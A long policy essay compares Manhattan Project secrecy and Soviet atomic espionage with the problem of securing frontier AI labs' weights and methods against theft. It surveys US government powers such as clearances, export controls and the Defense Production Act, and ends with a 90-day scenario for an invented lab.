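The Manhattan Project's secrecy rules worked unevenly. Germany and Japan seem to have learned nothing useful about the bomb before Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union, an American ally, got the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies.

### What the official figures count

Besides the leaks and the mishandled papers, the project's agents dealt with about 100 suspected espionage cases and 200 suspected sabotage cases, according to the official history that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) calls the espionage cases "confirmed", but the history calls them "suspected", so some may have been false alarms.

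The history counts the 1,500 leak cases separately from the 1,200 cases of mishandled papers, many of which may have revealed nothing to anybody.

If half a million people worked on the bomb, there was one leak case for roughly every 330 of them. The figure covers only what the agents noticed, so a spy who locked his safe, said nothing in bars and did his job well would not have appeared in any of these totals.

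The security officers judged their work more favorably, writing in their history that prompt action in each espionage case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the Energy Department accidentally omitted the page containing this claim when it declassified the rest. The same page praises the agents' skill. One worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, and others posed as exterminators and gamblers.

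The New York Times dates the security report to December 1945, which seems likelier for the finished text than Aftergood's date of 1944. Groves only commissioned the history late in 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The later date makes the mistake worse, because by then a Soviet code clerk had defected in Canada and exposed a British physicist who was passing on atomic secrets.

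The officers were wrong because they judged the danger by the attempts they had detected. They were also looking mainly for spies from countries other than the Soviet Union. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says that American counterintelligence ranked Germany first, Japan and Italy roughly level behind it, and the Soviet Union fourth.

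### The spies

Klaus Fuchs did by far the most damage at Los Alamos, according to the laboratory's historian, Carr (2020), in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*. Fuchs came with the British team, which Groves had not vetted himself, and first worked in New York on enriching uranium. In 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. He played a major role in developing implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. He lived behind the same fence and under the same censorship and travel rules as his colleagues.

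Isolation did hamper Fuchs for a while. Soviet intelligence lost track of him for months after he moved to New Mexico, where he didn't know whom to contact. His courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, found him again when Fuchs visited his sister, and later met him in New Mexico. Fuchs gave Gold sketches of the bomb, according to *Spies*, a history page from Los Alamos. American codebreakers' work on Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs in 1949. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years.

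Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and his professors recommended him for Los Alamos. He was already a Communist. In October 1944, on leave in New York, he went looking for Soviet intelligence officers and offered to help. He lived under the same site rules as Fuchs, and he too passed on information about the plutonium bomb. He also described ways of separating uranium isotopes.

The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him. Its evidence came from decrypted cables, which the government didn't want to reveal in court. Hall had also used a courier other than Gold, so Gold's confession was no help, as Wellerstein (2015) explains in *Why spy?*. The public learned what Hall had done when the government released the cables in 1995.

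The Army drafted David Greenglass, put him in the Special Engineer Detachment because he was a machinist, and happened to send him to Los Alamos, where he worked on models of the explosive lenses that set off the bomb. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a Soviet spy ring. Rosenberg couldn't visit New Mexico because Army counterintelligence knew he was a Communist, so Greenglass's wife, Ruth, went instead and recruited her husband.

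She later rented a flat in Albuquerque, and the Army gave Greenglass weekend passes to see her. Gold visited the flat on one of his trips to meet Fuchs. The Soviets had also compartmentalized poorly, since letting one courier know two spies in the same place broke a basic rule of espionage. Fuchs helped the FBI identify Gold in 1950, and Gold then led the FBI to Greenglass.

George Koval's story is less certain, because little has come out of the archives of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service that ran him. He was born in America, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, took an engineering degree in Moscow and returned as a spy under his own name. He needed a false story to cover his years abroad, and the Army evidently believed it. The Army drafted him too, and after he did well in its technical tests, it trained him further and sent him to the Special Engineer Detachment.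 He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio. It isn't clear exactly what he passed on. The FBI found out about him only years after he had gone back to Moscow.

Klehr and Haynes (2019) publicly identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. He was another soldier in the Detachment and worked on the bomb's firing circuits. The Army promoted him twice within months, and the director of the first bomb test asked for him back, calling him "extremely valuable". The FBI had no hint that he was a spy until an informant's report in 1954, three years after he had left the country. Nobody knows what he handed over. Carr thinks he saw only a small part of the project and knew much less than Fuchs.

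Greenglass, Koval and Seborer were all soldiers, and Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer all worked at the most isolated site. Military law could stop soldiers from leaving their posts, but a spy wanted to stay and had every reason to obey orders. Censors could read letters, but Gold collected papers in person.

### The suspects whom agents did catch

Wellerstein points out that General Groves's security force listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. It had more success elsewhere, mostly by following people outside the project.

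The clearest example of military command stopping a real spy is the case of Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who was spying for the GRU at the project's Chicago laboratory. The FBI was already watching his contact, Arthur Adams, a Soviet officer living illegally in the United States, and saw the two men meet. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army, without needing enough evidence to convict him, called him up and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war.

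The FBI had also hidden a microphone in a Communist organizer's house, and heard the Berkeley physicist Joseph Weinberg offer the organizer his help. Another Berkeley scientist, Martin Kamen, lost his job after lunch with a KGB officer who was posing as a diplomat. FBI and Army agents, unaware of each other's surveillance, tried to enter the restaurant at the same moment. Kamen later said he had talked only about nuclear medicine, and Haynes thinks that may be true.

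This method worked only if the spy met someone the FBI was watching. Gold was an ordinary-looking American chemist, and nobody followed him to New Mexico.

The KGB also failed at first. In 1942 Moscow sent its New York officers a list of American scientists to cultivate, but they never recruited any of them. They repeatedly tried to reach Oppenheimer, who brushed them off. Much of this failure was due to Stalin's purges rather than the project's security. The purges had removed so many KGB officers that by early 1941 the American operation had one experienced man left. From 1944 the KGB's best sources inside the project were volunteers, or people whose relatives recruited them after the Army had posted them there.

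### Germany and Japan

The recorded conversations of leading German physicists, whom the British interned at an English country house called Farm Hall, are good evidence that the secret held against Germany. When the BBC announced the Hiroshima bomb at six o'clock, Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. By the nine o'clock news, the physicists had accepted that the bomb was real. The historian David Holloway describes the scene in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

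Several wartime powers plausibly helped keep the secret. Compartmentalization meant that most people who talked too much knew little, and the voluntary press code kept most of the remaining hints out of the newspapers, though both depended heavily on consent.

The American press still broke the rules on atomic stories every couple of weeks, Wellerstein, then a historian at AIP, said in a radio interview. The president of the University of California, which managed Los Alamos, gave a speech about a secret laboratory working on a death ray that would end the war overnight. Wellerstein (2013) concludes in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that the secrecy needed a good deal of luck, since an enemy could have pieced the leaks together.

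Germany was badly placed to learn the secret. One of its agents in America, trained to run a secret radio station, was working for the FBI, which decided what the station sent to Germany. German spies also had much less chance of finding a sympathizer among the project's scientists, many of whom had fled Hitler.

Soviet spies got past the same fence, censors and criminal law that German spies would have faced. Germany's failure to learn the secret therefore probably owed more to its weak intelligence service than to any power Groves held. The controls still mattered, because even a weak service could have learned about the project from uncensored newspapers. Germany's whole atomic project employed perhaps 1,000 people, so news that the Americans were building huge factories might have been more useful to it than a blueprint.

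Much less is known about Japan, so its apparent failure to notice the leaks is weak evidence about how well the controls would have stopped a serious effort.

### The public and Congress

Groves also wanted to keep the project secret from Congress, which might have cut off its funding or investigated him after the war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarizes Wellerstein's account, in which the efforts to keep the secret from Congress and the Axis broadly succeeded and only the effort to keep it from allies such as the Soviet Union failed.

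The most useful power for keeping the secret was the War Department's control over the budget and over which legislators it briefed, since neither the Espionage Act nor isolation would have stopped a determined senator. Newspaper editors also did much to keep the secret by following the code.

The secrecy succeeded if it kept the project out of public debate, even if some people knew about it. Before Hiroshima, it was something of an "open secret" in Washington that the Army was working on an atomic weapon, according to the History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*.

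After the war, Groves told Congress that his security staff had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to root out disloyalty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that worrying about Congress may have drawn effort away from countering Soviet spies, which is plausible but hard to prove.

### How much time did the Soviets save?

Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union, but about 10,000 pages of material left the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, followed the American plutonium design.

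Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gave the best-known estimate, that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That would mean spying saved them two to three years. FAS mentioned estimates of about two years. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, wrote that espionage let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem.

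Gordin, the historian who criticized the release of the Smyth Report, doubts that spying saved the Soviets any time. They feared that the Americans had planted false information, so they laboriously checked what the spies sent. He accepts that the spying spared them a lot of uncertainty. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to measure, because the Soviets redid the work and most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium.

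Haynes takes the strongest opposing view, but he seems to overstate how much the Soviets saved. He told the Nuclear Museum that they avoided America's blind alleys and so needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower. The Soviet crash programme took four years from Hiroshima, longer than the Manhattan Project. Holloway gives official figures of over 600,000 people working on it in 1951, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Even without that half, the workforce was more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak.

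A shortage of raw material delayed the Soviets more than a shortage of ideas. In 1945 they didn't know where they would find enough uranium. Kurchatov estimated that the 100 tons of uranium oxide his colleagues found in a German town saved a year on the first experimental reactor. A later reactor, built to make plutonium, closed for about a year because of technical problems.

Two years still looks like a reasonable guess for how much time spying saved the Soviets. They had their first highly enriched uranium in 1951, which they could have used to make a simpler bomb without implosion. But spies had also supplied information about enrichment. Russell McNutt, a Communist engineer in New York, helped design the Oak Ridge plant and passed on its plans without having to live near it. Without that help, the uranium might have come later too.

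The Americans' shock at the Soviet bomb test in 1949 is a poor measure of how much the spies helped. American forecasts had ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, while Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947. But even a little time saved by spying may have mattered. In 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's attack on the South partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the United States.

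### What carries over to AI

A few lessons apply to an AI lab fairly directly:

- A trusted insider defeats most controls. Fuchs needed to understand implosion to do his job, so no rule limiting people to what they needed to know could have kept it from him. The same goes for a researcher who is improving a lab's training method.
- A count of detected incidents is a poor guide to the number of spies. A lab that has blocked many suspicious accounts and dismissed a few employees can't conclude that nobody is stealing from it.
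- Security staff may be watching the wrong country. A lab that looks mainly for people with ties to China could miss someone working for a friendly government or an American competitor.
- Good performance and obedience are weak evidence of loyalty. Seborer's managers competed for him.

Most of the atomic spies acted out of belief and risked decades in prison or execution. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will matter more as a motive when the target is a private company, because the penalties are lower. Ding's sentence of less than a year supports the point about penalties.

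The bigger difference is that stolen model weights are a finished product, whereas the Soviets still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium after getting the bomb's design. The weights are stored in a file, and a thief with suitable chips can copy it and have the model working within days. The thief can also quickly test whether the model is genuine, while Soviet scientists spent years checking information they couldn't fully trust.

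Model weights can't be used without computing power, just as the blueprints couldn't be used without plutonium. Running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, but a foreign lab that wanted thousands of copies to do AI research would need a large data centre. Limits on chip exports could therefore make stolen weights less useful.

Groves tried something similar by buying up high-quality uranium ore, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviets found more, and the stolen plutonium design helped them make a bomb from the poorer ore they had. A stolen training method could likewise help a lab with fewer chips get more out of them.

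Algorithmic secrets resemble the bomb's blueprints more than model weights do, because a recipient needs good researchers and a lot of computing to use them. The need for skilled people and resources protected the bomb from most countries, but not from the Soviet Union, which had excellent physicists. China's leading AI labs are also well able to use any algorithmic secrets they obtain.

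## Which powers could a government lend to private labs, and how fast?

A lab would need the federal government's help to protect its methods from rivals this capable. Groves got some of his powers within days of learning he would run the Manhattan Project. In September 1942, he pressed the War Production Board into giving the project priority over nearly every other customer for scarce materials. The government could still do a few things for a lab that quickly, but most of the useful measures depend on contracts, background checks or new laws, which take longer.

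### Becoming a contractor

A company that handles government secrets normally needs a facility clearance, an official finding that the company as a whole may hold classified information. It can't simply apply for one:

1. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company because it needs it for classified work.
2. The company reports its owners, debts and foreign income, and signs a security agreement with the government.
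3. The government investigates the company's top manager and the people who run its security, who all need personal clearances at the same level.
4. If foreign investors could influence the company, it has to limit their influence. OpenAI would have to show, for instance, that SoftBank's stake gave it no say over secret work.
5. The government approves the rooms and computer networks that will hold the secrets.

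This usually takes months, and the personal clearances can take longer. In early 2025 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most of them, took about 243 days on average to process a Top Secret case. An agency can grant an interim clearance within weeks if its first checks find nothing worrying.

The leading labs already have a start. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden suggest that labs get security clearances for the staff who will deal with the government's classified model tests.

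But clearances don't make a lab's existing commercial work secret. A lab could ask the Pentagon to pay for its next training method, and the government could then classify it. The lab would then have to keep most of its foreign staff away from the work, and would need permission to use the method in anything it sold.

Agencies could also use their purchasing power more gently, by buying AI only from developers whose security passes an audit. For RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They say the White House budget office could start such a requirement without a new statute, but they expect only medium results because a lab that found the rules too strict could give up its federal customers.

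### Help for willing companies

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. That deadline passed on October 3. The agencies may offer these companies:

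- intelligence about who is trying to steal from them;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint exercises in which experts attack the companies' AI systems;
- better physical and computer security at data centres;
- security research that no company could do alone.

The vetting could matter most, because an agency can check a name against files that labs aren't allowed to see. Agencies could also start quickly, since a briefing on a known threat needs a cleared listener and a secure room but no new law. However, a lab can't demand any of this, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights. The agencies also don't have to publish whom they are helping.

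Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. So a lab in Anthropic's position might still get warnings about spies, but only if an official made an exception.

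Mitch and colleagues rate voluntary help as the weakest of the four approaches they compare, because each company decides how much to do. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, explains why companies do too little. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A lab that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't.

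### Early access for the government

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

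A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence. Developers still decide when to release their models (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*).

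The order does little to help a lab keep secrets. It provides for confidentiality and protection against disloyal insiders during the government's tests, but those tests also let more people learn what an unreleased model can do.

Officials were due to finish the detailed framework in early August. Semafor reported that the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish it. Semafor's columnist thought there wasn't much to hide yet, and that the real purpose was to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to keep the test results secret, but a weaker reason to hide how the process works.

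In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish what triggers a review, how long it can last and how a developer can appeal. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with public technical thresholds and secret methods of assessment. When she wrote in August, about 100 organizations had early access to models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organizations.

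The process may not be fully voluntary. De Mooy thinks labs probably go along because resisting would leave them worse off, and mentions that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Levi and colleagues warn that a lab that stays out may be at a disadvantage for government contracts. A critic told Fortune (2026) that officials could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic. The framework was still unpublished by October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the system "de facto" licensing.

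Axios says the administration rejected or pulled back unreleased models, which nobody has named. If the report is right, officials can already get a lab to hold back a model without the legal power to order it.

### The "AI Force"

On September 19 Trump announced that he was forming an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force. According to *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’* (Earle, 2026), he promised not to hinder the industry and said the government would look for bad conduct through the existing criminal justice system. The comparison is misleading because the Space Force is a branch of the armed forces that Congress created by statute in 2019, and a president can't create another branch by announcing it on social media.

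On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which seems to be the same idea under a new name but looks much more like a committee. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is meant to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Days earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

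The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

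No announcement has given the task force power over a lab, but its members keep the considerable powers of their own offices. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Ferguson's FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Orders a company can't refuse

Export control is the fastest compulsory power. In June, for example, a Commerce Department letter kept two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for an option between the two.

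A lab could also ask for such a letter. Anyone who wilfully breaks US export law can go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum for ordinary trade-secret theft. If the letter covered the lab's weights and training technology, an employee who sent them to a foreign company would risk that sentence, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a foreign government would benefit. But the letter wouldn't cover Americans who moved between American labs, and the lab's own foreign researchers would need licences to keep working.

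The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the nearest modern equivalent of the priority that Groves got. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and direct scarce materials, services and facilities to defence needs. A supplier normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order, and anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a year in prison. The government could use this to move a lab's security equipment to the front of a manufacturer's queue.

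Using the Act against a lab is harder. De Mooy mentions the Act as the one way the government might force a company to hand over a model. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can refuse an order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. Anthropic could argue that Claude without its usual limits is a product it doesn't offer. Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Act against the company in February, but he chose the supply-chain label instead, so the courts never had to decide the question.

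The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make labs report their large training runs and the measures they took to protect their model weights. President Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025.

The Act's provision for voluntary agreements would suit the labs better. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if they cooperate under an agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it in August 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, about five months after declaring a national emergency over COVID-19. Frontier labs could use it to adopt the same strict security rules on the same day, so that none fell behind by going first. The provision is permanent, whereas most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

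### A new law, or state ownership

A statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act could add licences, inspections and criminal penalties, though rules that made private research secret would raise First Amendment problems. Congress took months to pass the original Act, even though hardly anyone at the time thought private companies should control the bomb. Senator McMahon introduced his bill in December 1945, Truman signed it in August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

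Mitch and colleagues describe a milder law, under which a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect high-risk developers, try to hack into them, and suspend their operations if they failed to protect their models. They expect this to give the best security of their four approaches and to cost the industry the most. The law would protect weights well without making it a crime to talk about a training method.

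A pending bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. De Mooy warns that such thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. A lab with a valuable enough new method might therefore need too little computing for the law to cover it.

Nationalization would meet the requirement in classification law, because the government would own the lab's weights and methods. It would also let an official command the whole company, much as Groves commanded the Manhattan Project. But a president can't take over a lab alone. In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, which for a leading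 lab would probably be hundreds of billions of dollars.

The government could instead buy part of a company. Buntz (2026) raised this possibility in June in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. A minority stake wouldn't give the government control of the company's information. Even if it bought every share in Anthropic, the company's best researchers could leave for OpenAI the following week.

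### For and against a national project

Harris and Harris (2025) make the most detailed case for state involvement in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, a consultancy, and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They mainly argue that the United States has no lead over China until it secures its labs, because China can copy whatever the labs discover.

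One proposal calls for a new data centre with security built in from the start, because many parts of existing ones come from China. It pairs this with a counterintelligence campaign that would also disrupt rival projects. Under the proposal, no single person should be able to command the resulting AI, much as the nuclear chain of command is meant to limit any one officer. It discusses both nationalization and contracts, and warns that some of the security measures would take months or years.

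The strongest objection to requiring clearances comes from Harris and Harris's own description of the workforce. They write that a large fraction of researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. A project that required clearances would lose most of them, and research would slow down while it looked for replacements, which it might not find. Harris and Harris also say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, but the public evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews.

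*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, November 30, 2026) argues that the government should take responsibility for the labs' security instead of leaving it to them as a business decision. This is persuasive, since a theft could hurt many people who own no shares in the lab. But relying on the president makes unaccountable secrecy more likely. The administration already keeps its rules for reviewing models secret and has punished a lab for refusing contract terms. A lab might reasonably worry about giving the same officials details of its defences and a say over its staff.

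In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. They expect that China would try to sabotage the project, by hacking or even by attacking data centres, rather than let the United States gain permanent dominance. A huge guarded complex in the desert would be easy to find.

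This seems right about a single dramatic project. It is less convincing as a reason to leave labs poorly protected, and the three men want stronger protection for weights. China might be just as frightened by a private lab close to superintelligence. A sudden silence could alarm it too, as the missing fission papers alarmed Flyorov. The government could reduce that risk by tightening security gradually and announcing that it was doing so, while keeping the details secret.

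### An illustrative case: secrecy in 90 days

This example uses an invented lab with 3,000 staff in San Francisco, which discovers that its unreleased model can do nearly all of the lab's AI research. Forty people can access the full weights, and 300 know the new training methods. Of those 300, 100 are foreign persons who can't get ordinary clearances, and 50 of the others already have Top Secret clearances from Pentagon work. The lab wants wartime secrecy within 90 days. The government is friendly, but the country isn't at war and Congress passes no new law.

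| Power | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The chief executive cuts access to the project | One manager runs security for every team | Suppliers accept stricter contracts | Orders to suppliers or other labs |
| Criminal penalties | Trade-secret law | An export control letter | Classification rules for new government work | Prison for a careless remark to an American friend |
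| Classification | None | The government's own test results | New research that an agency commissions | The lab's existing weights and methods |
| Keeping staff | Personal appeals | New share grants | Larger grants for those with other offers | A draft or a ban on changing jobs |
| Vetting | A review of access logs | Checks against government files, some interim clearances | More interim clearances | Full clearances for most of the 300 |
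| Isolation | Fewer connections, two-person approval | A cap on outgoing data at one site | A small isolated network for running the model | Isolated training at full scale |
| Publication | A ban on papers and talks | A government request to other labs | The same request, if they still agree | Control of the press or foreign labs |
| Consent | An explanation to the 300 | A protected channel for objections | Whatever trust the lab has earned | Loyalty by order |

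On the first day, the lab has to decide whether to tell the government. If it does, it can ask for intelligence and vetting help, but officials may respond as they did to Anthropic and shut out the 100 foreign researchers overnight. If it keeps quiet, it gets no help, and a competitor or an employee may tell officials first. The lab should probably tell them at once and ask for the foreign researchers' licences before any export letter takes effect.

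The lab should also go on selling its older models, because withdrawing everything would tell competitors that something had happened.

By day 30, two-person approval and the cap on outgoing data have made the weights much safer but the methods only slightly safer. The lab has told 300 people that they know the most valuable secret in the industry, and any competitor that has guessed what is going on and made them an offer has confirmed it.

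Top Secret clearances won't arrive in time. If the lab applied on day 1 for its 150 uncleared Americans, an average case would finish in the eighth month. Interim clearances could help staff a small classified project by day 90. The other researchers would continue unclassified commercial research under ordinary contracts.

Disclosure rules also continue to apply. California's SB 53 requires large labs to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, though the state can keep them confidential. A publicly traded lab will probably have to file a quarterly report before day 90, and its lawyers will have to decide whether investors need to know about the discovery. Federal rules keep classified information out of such filings, but the discovery isn't classified. Employees who know about it can't safely trade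 the company's shares.

After the 90 days, the lab might be able to stop criminals and most spies from copying the weights, but probably not the most capable states. It couldn't train the next model in full isolation, and any of the 300 could resign and join a competitor.

Groves would also have missed the deadline. Three months after he took command, he had chosen the site for Los Alamos, but the scientists hadn't moved in.

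The lab could do better by preparing earlier. It could apply for clearances a year ahead, agree with the Commerce Department on licences for its foreign researchers, and build the isolated network before it had anything to put on it. This would take money and research time, and the lab's investors would have to pay without knowing whether the emergency would ever come.
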